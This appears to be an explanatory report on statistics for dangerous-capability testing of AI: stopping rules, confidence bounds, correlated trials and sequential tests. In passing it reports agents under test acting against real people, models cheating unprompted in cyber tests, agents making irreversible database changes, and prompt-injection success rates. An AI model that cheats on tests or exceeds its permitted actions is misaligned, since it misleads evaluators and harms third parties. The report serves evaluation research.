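# Stopping rules and confidence guarantees for adaptive capability testing of AI

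## Trials, capability and the claims that testing can support

An adaptive capability test uses an AI system's earlier results to decide which task it gets next, when testing ends, or both. In some examinations for people, candidates who answer well get harder questions, which lets the examiner ask fewer questions overall. Testers of AI systems have good reason to do the same, because the tests most relevant to safety are slow and expensive. But it is hard to justify conclusions from the results. Suppose a developer watches a system fail at a simulated cyberattack a few times, stops testing, and announces that the system cannot carry out such attacks. That is a statistical claim, and the fewer trials there are, the more it depends on assumptions about the system, the tasks or how the developer ran them.

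### Why developers test before release, and what a trial costs

Developers test for dangerous capabilities before release to decide which safeguards a system needs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind does this. The company defines capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which someone could misuse a system to cause severe harm, and maps each threshold to a score on a set of test tasks. If a system scores below that level, the company can make an "inability" argument that the system cannot do the harmful thing and so needs no special protection. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists similar frameworks at Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The usual concerns are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research.

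Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests models to find risks before they reach the public. Its *Incident Report* (2026) shows that testing can itself do harm. In July 2026, AISI found that agents under test, with open internet access and some safety filters off, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

A trial is one attempt by the system at one task, which a grader scores as a success or a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the word in the same way and explains that one trial per task is not enough because the same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The success rate, p, is the probability that a trial of a stated kind succeeds. The kind covers the task, or the rule for picking tasks, and the elicitation method, meaning the prompts, tools, agent software, further training and computing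 budget that evaluators use to draw out a system's best performance.

Trials that resemble a real attack can be slow and expensive. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, using figures from an AISI paper, reports that the best attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at a 32-step simulated attack cost about $80 and took around ten hours. A hundred such attempts would cost about $8,000 and take about a thousand hours of running time, though evaluators can run many side by side. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and that of a pass over a related benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

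A large developer can afford such sums, but skilled people are harder to find. Anthropic considers human grading the gold standard, but also slow and expensive. Some assessments need human participants as well as graders, such as those in which novices attempt a task with and without an AI system's help. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these assessments take longer than automated tests.

### Four quantities called capability

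Before counting trials, an evaluator has to decide which quantity they should estimate. At least four different quantities are called capability, and they can differ widely, as the example of Heron, a hypothetical cyber agent, shows. Heron's developer gives it 20 tasks under two elicitation methods. The first is standard, and the second is the strongest the developer knows, with better tools and a much larger budget of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

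| Type of task | Number of tasks | Success rate, standard method | Success rate, strongest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a known flaw | 12 | 90% | 97% |
| Find and exploit a new flaw | 6 | 30% | 70% |
| Take over a whole network | 2 | 2% | 40% |

Under the standard method, Heron's success rate on a network takeover is 2%. Its average over the whole set is 63%, because most of the tasks are easy. If the developer replaced the twelve easy tasks with twelve middling ones, the average would drop to 27% without any change in Heron. A latent ability is meant to capture what stays the same. The evaluator infers it, as a position on a scale, from the tasks Heron passes and how hard they are, and it should not depend on which tasks the developer picked. A fourth measure is the best performance that any elicitation method can draw out. On network takeover this is at least 40%, and perhaps more,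 because nobody has tried every method.

Suppose a regulator sets the capability threshold, written p0 when it is a success rate, at 10% on network takeover. Heron's success rate is well below the threshold with the standard method but four times the threshold with the strongest method. The 63% average, the figure most likely to appear in a headline, is almost irrelevant to whether Heron crosses the threshold.

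Evaluators rarely state which quantity their published scores estimate. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that every benchmark score depends on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. The most common is classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. In practice, this means reporting a plain average, which treats all tasks as equally informative. Item response theory (IRT) replaces the average with a latent ability. Other theories replace the single number with a list of skills, and allow for test-takers who have the skills for a task but slip, or who lack them but guess right.

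To test whether the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson applied four theories to seven openly available language models on eight tasks, with questions worded several ways. The models ranked mostly the same by average score as by latent ability. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks and a lower ability score on one of them, because that task had easier questions. Social reasoning scores also differed markedly between two skill-based theories, since only one allowed missing world knowledge as a separate explanation for failure. The choice of theory may therefore matter little for ranking models, but it can change whether a model is judged to have passed a threshold.

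Their point about error matters more for safety testing. Theories built for people treat mistakes as noise that averages out. AI systems also shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding context, so Jo and Wilson write a more realistic model, roughly, as

score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error.

Repeating a trial under identical conditions averages out only the last term. A hundred trials with one unlucky prompt give a precise estimate of the success rate with that prompt only. Jo and Wilson therefore want evaluators to fill in an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under a different theory. They consider the objection that benchmarks are engineering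 tools and don't need any of this. The objection seems fair for a team comparing two versions of a product, but much less so for a developer who offers a score as evidence of safety.

The gap between Heron's 2% and its 40% fits a distinction long made in cognitive science between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because the wording confuses her. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", so failure under one prompt does not prove that the model lacks the capability.

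A model's test score can depend heavily on the software used to run it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory error. With new agent software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt. Computing resources have a smaller effect; in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one coding benchmark differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous set-ups.

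An evaluator may have good reasons to restrict the elicitation method. AISI limits one group of cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time, and states that this understates what frontier models can do. The limit is sensible for tracking a trend, but it makes the results a weak basis for a negative capability claim, which is a claim that a system's capability lies below a stated threshold, because an attacker could use more tokens.

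### Why "the capability is present" is the hypothesis to reject

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the tester rejects only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. In most research, the null hypothesis is that there is nothing to find, for example that a drug has no effect or that two groups do not differ. This convention rewards poor testing when applied to dangerous capabilities. A developer who ran three trials and saw the model fail each time could report "no significant evidence" of the capability, as could a developer who ran no trials.

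For safety, the null hypothesis should be that the capability is present (p ≥ p0), and the developer has to gather enough evidence to reject it. Three failures are far from enough, because a system with a true success rate of 10% would fail three trials in a row 73% of the time.

The evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false clearance is declaring a capability below the threshold when it is at or above it, and α is the highest probability of this error that the test permits. A false alarm is declaring a capability at or above the threshold when it is below it, and β is the corresponding limit. False alarms lead to delay, more testing and unnecessary safeguards, while a false clearance puts a dangerous system into use. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since a missed capability has worse consequences than an extra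 test. This is a reason to set a small α and allow a larger β.

The guarantee β provides is limited, because with α at 5% and β at 20%, distinguishing a success rate of 9.9% from one of 10% would take more than half a million trials. Test designers therefore pick a lower success rate and limit false alarms only for systems at or below it.

α is the chance that a dangerous system gets cleared, but it is also easily misread as the chance that a cleared system is dangerous. If α stays at 5% and β at 20%, and 50 of 100 systems are dangerous, evaluators will on average clear 2.5 of the dangerous ones and 40 of the others, so about 6% of the cleared systems are dangerous. If 90 of the 100 are dangerous, evaluators using the same test will on average clear 4.5 of those and 8 of the others, and the share rises to 36%.

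Instead of a verdict, evaluators often report a confidence interval, which is a range of values for p calculated from the results. Its coverage is the probability, before anyone runs a trial, that the procedure will give a range containing the true value. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10. The standard exact interval with 95% coverage runs from 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the later one. The later version may well be better, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that. Intervals and tests are two forms of the same calculation, so if an upper bound with 95% coverage lies below p0, the evaluator can reject "the capability is present" with α at 5%.

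### What one success proves and what failures leave open

Barnett and Thiergart hold that a success conclusively establishes a lower bound on a system's capability, since the system can do at least that much, but that failures establish no upper bound, since better tools or further training might turn them into successes. Successes and failures do differ in weight as evidence, but both claims need some qualification.

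Someone has to read the record of a successful trial before it counts, because the model may have cheated or got the right answer by coincidence. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's cyber tests, between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs involved unprompted cheating, depending on the model. Harding and Sharadin give an example of coincidence, in which a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly without doing any addition.

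Even a genuine success proves only that p is above zero. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that emits random text. It has a tiny chance of producing any given correct answer, but nobody would call it capable. If the threshold p0 is 10%, one success in 200 trials shows that the system can do the task, but is also strong evidence that its success rate is below the threshold. If a single success would be catastrophic, the threshold should be much lower.

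Enough independent failures to elicit a capability put a numerical upper bound on the success rate under the conditions tested. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore somewhat too pessimistic when they write that a failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the system lacks it. However, repeating the test does not extend that bound to elicitation methods that nobody tried.

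How much this matters depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse, evaluators need only do better than the attackers. Even that can be hard, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, an attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. A misaligned system acting on its own is worse, because it might use capabilities that no human tester managed to draw out.

A system can fail a trial because the task itself is flawed. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model scores zero over a hundred trials, the cause is usually a broken task. Its Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. In ordinary product testing, somebody will notice and fix a broken task, but in a dangerous-capability test the developer hopes to see failures, so there is less pressure to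 investigate them. Anthropic's remedy is to keep a reference solution for every task, a known working answer that passes the graders and shows that the task can be solved.

### Choosing the next task and choosing when to stop

Developers already adapt their tests informally. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may begin with part of a large benchmark and run the rest only if early results come close to a level of concern. This is a simple stopping rule, a rule for deciding from the results so far whether to run another trial. An evaluator can adapt when to stop without adapting which task comes next, for example by drawing tasks at random and stopping as soon as the evidence suffices. An evaluator can also do the reverse, choosing each task based on the previous answer but always stopping after fifty tasks.

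Stopping early can raise the probability of clearing a system wrongly. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and an evaluator checks the results after 5, 8, 11 and 13 trials, stopping and clearing the system if it has at most 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes respectively. Taken alone, each check would clear a system exactly at the threshold less than 5% of the time. But the evaluator has four chances to make this mistake, so the overall probability of false clearance is 7.9%, and it keeps growing with further checks of the same kind. A valid sequential method makes each check stricter so that the overall probability stays within α.

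Adaptive choice of tasks affects what the results estimate. Heron averages 63% over its full set under the standard method. A test that gave it mostly tasks of medium difficulty, where a success or failure is most informative about its ability, would record a success rate near 30%. More trials would only make that 30% more precise. The evaluator could estimate the full-set average from these results by modelling how difficulty affects success or by correcting for the probability with which the test picked each task. Estimating success on network takeover, which such a test might never have tried, would require the model.

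## What a run of failures proves about a success rate

If a system fails every trial, simple algebra gives an upper limit on its success rate. The limit holds only if the trials are independent, and in tests of AI systems they are often far from independent.

### The zero-success bound

Suppose a system succeeds with probability p on every trial, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. It then fails n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A system exactly at the threshold p0 would produce a clean record with probability (1 − p0)^n, and a more capable one would do so less often. If the evaluator clears only systems that fail all n trials, (1 − p0)^n is therefore the highest possible probability of false clearance. Requiring it to be at most α and taking logarithms gives

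n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0).

| Threshold p0 | Failures needed at 95% confidence (α = 5%) | Failures needed at 99% confidence (α = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more trials, while dividing the threshold p0 by ten requires about ten times as many.

These numbers are minimums. A system with a 10% success rate fails 28 trials in a row 5.2% of the time, so any rule that clears a system after 28 straight failures exceeds the 5% limit, regardless of how it decides when to stop. To clear a system with fewer trials, an evaluator must make a further assumption, for example that failure on easy tasks makes success on hard ones unlikely.

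Solving the same formula for the success rate gives an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/n) after n failures. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for early drug trials, where a handful of patients may show no side effects. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but it does not show that the combination is harmless.

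At 95% confidence the bound is close to 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the "rule of three". According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. The rule is slightly cautious. After 20 failures it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. After 300 failures, both round to 1.0%.

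### When some trials succeed

One or two successes do not rule out a negative capability claim, but they raise the upper bound on the success rate. The exact bound, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the success rate at which the probability of k or fewer successes in n trials equals α. When k = 0, it reduces to the formula above.

Small samples leave the success rate very uncertain. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues, 2017) gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 71.6% for one success in five trials, and 3.2% to 37.9% for three in twenty. These intervals are two-sided, so they allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs only the upper end, so the whole 5% can be allowed there. After 29 straight failures, the one-sided upper bound is 9.8% and the two-sided one is 11.9%, so an evaluator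 with a 10% threshold needs to know which bound their software reports.

Many evaluators instead use a simpler interval based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. The interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate over n trials. When every trial fails, p̂ is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero, as if the evaluator were certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and found that these intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

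They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and recommend two replacements: the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. This is good advice for ordinary error bars, but the Wilson interval can be too lenient for clearing a dangerous system. Its one-sided 95% bound falls below 10% after only 25 failures, yet a system with a 10% success rate fails 25 trials in a row 7.2% of the time, above the intended 5%. The Bayesian interval needs 28 failures, almost as many as the exact method. Since a clearance test is meant to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a system at or below α, the exact bound justifies its few extra trials.

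### The chance of clearing a safe system

An evaluator also wants to clear systems that really are below the threshold. A test's power is the probability that it clears such a system, and the zero-success test has low power. A system with a true success rate of 1%, a tenth of the threshold, fails all 29 trials only 75% of the time. The other 25% of the time, it succeeds at least once and causes a false alarm.

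The remedy is to run more trials and allow a few successes. Each test below has at most a 5% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 10% or higher.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of clearing a system at 5% | Chance of clearing a system at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 98% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% | 99% |

Seventeen extra trials cut the false alarm rate for the system with a 1% success rate from 25% to 8%. A system whose success rate is half the threshold is still hard to clear with any of these tests, so a developer who expects a rate that close to the threshold should plan a much larger test.

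The evaluator has to choose a row before starting. An evaluator who plans 29 trials but would extend to 46 if one succeeds has a 7.2% chance of clearing a system at the threshold, so extending a test requires sequential methods. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats negative capability claims as one-sided tests of this kind and concludes that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

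### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Someone reading a clean result may care less about error rates than about how much safer the system now looks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, answers this with a likelihood ratio. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the system produces harmful output at an elevated rate p1 or at an acceptable rate p2, usually half of p1. A clean result in n trials has the likelihood ratio

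Λ = [(1 − p1) / (1 − p2)]^n.

The new odds that the rate is elevated equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. If Λ is 1, the result is not evidence either way.

Kaur's main example is a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, the size of a public set called AdvBench. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a run with no harmful outputs has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their probability of the elevated rate from 50% to 44%, a small change for 520 trials. Exactly one harmful output has a ratio of 1.54 and would raise the probability to 61%.

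If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean result lowers the probability that the system has the elevated rate from 50% to 7%. A single harmful output is also evidence for the acceptable rate, because we would expect about five from a system with a 1% rate.

So when harm is fairly common a clean result is the stronger evidence, and when harm is rare a single failure is. Kaur calculates that they are equally strong at a rate of about

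ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)],

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the elevated one. For 520 prompts and r = ½, this is 0.133%. The answer depends on the choice of r. If "acceptable" means a tenth of the elevated rate instead of half, the crossing moves up to about 0.25%, and if it means that the system cannot do the harmful thing at all, then one genuine success settles the matter at any rate.

Rejecting a success rate at 95% confidence can still leave only modest evidence against it relative to a lower rate. A run of 299 failures is enough to reject a 1% success rate, but it reduces the odds of 1% against 0.5% by a factor of only 4.5. Reducing them tenfold takes 458 failures.

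Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any single result could move the odds, given how many trials the evaluator can run. If the evaluator can run at most 100,000 trials and r = ½, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

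One alternative is a procedure that separates dangerous systems from acceptable ones more sharply. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative figures, that a red-team campaign, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign would then divide the odds that a system is dangerous by nine. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, even five failures would divide those odds by less than eight. To learn the success rate against dangerous systems, the evaluator has to try the campaign on a model already known to have the capability.

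When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one based on the last reply, the prompts are not independent, so the whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur considers counting each prompt as a trial the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the formula in their own favour.

### When 300 trials count as ten

The same miscount can happen on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose an evaluator tries each of ten tasks 30 times and all 300 trials fail. The formula for 300 independent trials gives an upper bound of 1% on the success rate. But if the system either always solves a given task or never does, the last 29 attempts at each task add no information. The evaluator then has only ten independent failures, which give a bound of 26%. The system could be able to solve about a quarter of all such tasks, and the evaluator may have happened to pick ten that it can't. If a fault in the agent software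 made every trial fail, the 300 trials would count as one, and the bound would be 95%.

If the repeated runs of each task are independent, the 1% figure is still a correct bound on the average success rate over those ten tasks. Developers usually want to make a claim about other tasks of the same kind, and the figure does not bound the success rate on those.

Statisticians measure how alike repeated attempts at a task are with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if all tasks have the same success rate and 1 if each task always gives the same result. For coding, ρ is high. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems gave the same result on all five runs, and ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95.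 Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the same 99 problems.

Results vary more from run to run on tasks that involve searching and using tools. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, using up to 64 trials per question. The lowest correlation was on the hardest questions, where the weaker model, GPT-4o, answered 6.6% correctly.

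Accidental damage is even less consistent from run to run. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, gave agents access to simulated business databases and checked whether they made harmful, irreversible changes. No task led to damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on one task in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. The correlation was about 0.2 in the main pooled analysis. A missing skill may well cause more consistent failures than carelessness, but Zhou and colleagues also sampled the models' answers with less randomness.

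To see what these correlations do to the bound, let each task have its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters a and b. The average success rate is then a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). From the formula in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the probability that m attempts at one task all fail is

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1).

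With ten tasks, we raise this to the tenth power and find the average success rate at which the result equals 5%. This gives the following bounds for the 300 failures.

| Correlation ρ | Upper bound on the average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.5% |
| 0.74 (the median for coding) | 13% |
| 1 | 26% |

A common shortcut divides the number of trials by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get an effective sample size. For ρ = 0.3, it reduces 300 trials to 31 and gives a bound of about 9%, twice the figure in the table. Kaur therefore treats it as a rough guide and prefers to model the dependence directly. The shortcut does show why repeating a task has limited value, since any number of repeats counts for at most 1/ρ independent trials. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied it to language models that rated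 the same answer ten times and found that the ten ratings counted for between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

A run of failures contains no information about ρ, because when every trial fails, the results have no variation to divide between task differences and chance. The evaluator has to use a value from easier tasks or other systems and assume that it applies to the tasks and system being tested.

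Using more tasks avoids most of the problem. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of trials, spreading them over as many tasks as possible minimizes the error in the average score. In their example, trying 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying ten tasks 40 times each. Trying 300 independently chosen tasks once each would give the 1% bound for any value of ρ.

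But different tasks may share an origin. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect of this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to another. When they came from ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between tasks from the same software repository was only about 0.03. Ten versions of one simulated network are probably more like problems from one mathematics template, though an evaluator would have to measure the correlation to confirm this.

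Whether an evaluation procedure passes can depend on what counts as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports that a procedure raised no false detections in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. Counting each component separately in each operating condition gives 54 cases and a bound of 5.4%. The study used the stricter count of 20, but both bounds were below its preset limit of 20%. With a limit of 10%, the procedure would have passed only under the count of 54.

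### What a low success rate means to a persistent attacker

A success rate describes one attempt, but an attacker can often try again. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1% success rate, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Over 300 attempts it becomes 95%. The same calculation explains why 299 trials without a success rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence, since a system with that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in that many trials.

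Developers often report the results of repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over tasks. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, where p_i is the success rate on task i. To estimate it from N runs of a task, an evaluator calculates how often k runs chosen at random from the N would include a success, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out. If all N runs fail, the estimate is zero for every k up to N, but the evaluator still needs an upper bound.

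*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n runs per task do not determine pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when k is greater than n. This holds even with unlimited tasks, unless the evaluator assumes something about how difficulty varies. Suppose an evaluator tries each of many tasks once and 1% of the trials succeed. Every task might have a 1% success rate, in which case 300 attempts at any one of them would have a 95% chance of at least one success. But the result is equally consistent with the system always solving one task in a hundred and never solving the rest, in which case 300 attempts at a random task would have only a 1% chance.

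Real attacks can fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI agent. Against Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight, so repetition helped the attackers, but much less than the simple formula predicts. Correlation also matters less when an attacker can switch targets. An attacker who tries 300 randomly chosen networks once each, with an average success rate of 1%, has a 95% chance of breaking into at least one, even if each network is either always or never vulnerable.

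The threshold should therefore depend on the threat. The think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, describes the central question of capability testing as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. To set the threshold, the evaluator needs to know how many attempts that actor gets, K, and the highest acceptable probability that at least one succeeds, δ. The threshold for one attempt is then p0 = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K), or roughly δ/K when δ is small. With this threshold, the zero-success formula gives a number of trials needed that grows in proportion to K.

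| Attempts available to the attacker | Threshold p0 if δ = 5% | Clean trials needed (α = 5%) | Threshold p0 if δ = 50% | Clean trials needed (α = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 | 6.7% | 44 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 | 0.69% | 433 |
| 300 | 0.017% | 17,522 | 0.23% | 1,297 |

To show that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 trials without a success for every attempt the attacker can make. The regulator's 10% threshold for Heron's network takeovers would make sense if an intruder's first failure alerted the defenders, but it is too high if the intruder can try seven times unnoticed. A system just below the threshold would then give the intruder a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once.

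These figures assume that the attacker's attempts are independent. This assumption is cautious if the attempts tend to fail together, but not if the attacker learns from each failure and improves.

The severity of the harm matters separately, because it determines how strong the evidence should be. Kaur derives the required likelihood ratio from how much worse it is to release a dangerous system than to delay a release unnecessarily. If it is a hundred times worse and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a run with no successes has to lower the odds of the elevated rate a hundredfold. With r = ½, that takes 915 trials for an elevated rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. Claude Opus 4.6's best attempt at a simulated network attack cost $80 and took ten hours. If each trial used as much money and time, 9,204 trials would cost about $740,000 and take about 92,000 hours of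 running time.

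## Testing one trial at a time: Wald's sequential test

Fixing the number of trials in advance can be wasteful. An evaluator who plans 46 trials and sees five successes in the first ten already knows the answer, but still has 36 trials to run. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces the solution to the Second World War, when Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met a version of this problem as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group. Their question led the mathematician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis, in which the tester decides after every trial, based on the results so far, whether to run another. Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) set out its best-known method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT).

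### The running likelihood ratio

The SPRT compares two exact success rates. One is the threshold, p0. The other, p_s, is a lower rate at which the evaluator wants to clear the system reliably. Suppose the dangerous rate p0 is 10%, the safe rate p_s is 1%, α is 5% and β is 10%. After each trial the evaluator calculates

L = (probability of the results so far if the rate is 1%) / (probability of the same results if the rate is 10%).

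L is the reciprocal of Kaur's ratio, so a higher L is more reassuring. It starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The evaluator clears the system once L reaches an upper limit B, flags it as dangerous once L falls to a lower limit A, and otherwise runs another trial.

The limits follow from a short argument. Every sequence of results that ends in clearance is at least B times as probable at the safe rate as at the dangerous rate. Adding up all such sequences gives

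P(clear, if the rate is 1%) ≥ B × P(clear, if the rate is 10%).

The probability of false clearance is therefore at most 1/B, and by the same reasoning the probability of a false alarm is at most A. Wald then assumed that L lands exactly on a limit when the test stops, which turns the inequalities into equalities. Solving them gives B = (1 − β)/α = 18 and A = β/(1 − α) = 0.105. The evaluator does not need to know how L is distributed. The lecture notes *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* call this the "SPRT miracle".

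With these limits, the rule depends only on the counts of successes and failures.

| Successes so far | Flag if failures so far are at most | Clear when failures reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 31 |
| 1 | 0 | 55 |
| 2 | 24 | 79 |
| 3 | 48 | 103 |

A system with no successes needs 31 failures to be cleared. Each success offsets about 24 failures. A success on the first trial ends the test, because one success is ten times as likely at the dangerous rate as at the safe one.

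### How long the test takes

Wald also found a formula for the average number of trials. The logarithm of L is a sum with one term per trial, and *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that the expected total of such a sum is the expected number of terms times the average term. At a 1% success rate the average term is

0.01 × ln 0.1 + 0.99 × ln 1.1 = 0.0713.

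If the test stops with L exactly on a limit, the logarithm of L ends at ln 18 = 2.89 with probability 90% and at ln 0.105 = −2.25 with probability 10%, for an average of 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by the average rise per trial, 0.0713, gives about 33 trials. At a 10% success rate, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.144 per trial and ends at an average of −1.99, which gives about 14 trials.

Both figures are too low because L often jumps past a limit, which statisticians call overshoot. If a system fails ten trials and succeeds twice, L drops to 0.026, well below the lower limit of 0.105. Counting every possible sequence of results gives true averages of 38 trials at the safe rate and 21 at the dangerous one.

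Overshoot also changes the error rates. The probability of a false alarm is 4.3%, less than half of what the evaluator was willing to accept, while the probability of false clearance is 5.01%, slightly too high. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, stress that Wald's limits guarantee only that the two error probabilities sum to at most α + β. Either probability can exceed the rate the evaluator chose for it, and they note that two packages for the statistical language R use Wald's limits anyway.

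The simplest fix is to set B at 1/α = 20 and A at β = 0.1, which guarantees both error limits. Clearance then takes 32 straight failures, the probability of false clearance falls to 4.6%, and the average length at the safe rate rises to 39 trials. Fischer and Ramdas propose a way to avoid some of the extra trials this adds. When L is close enough to a limit to overshoot it, their method enlarges the next step by as much as the error guarantee allows. Their test never stops later than the test with the simple fix.

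For success-or-failure trials, a computer can calculate the exact error probabilities, so an evaluator can adjust the limits directly. Keeping B at 18 and raising A from 0.105 to 0.165 removes most of the unneeded protection against false alarms. The evaluator then flags any system that succeeds even once in the first six trials. The probability of false clearance is 4.8% and that of a false alarm is 8.9%. The average number of trials falls to 35 at the safe rate and 16 at the dangerous rate.

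### In what sense the test is optimal

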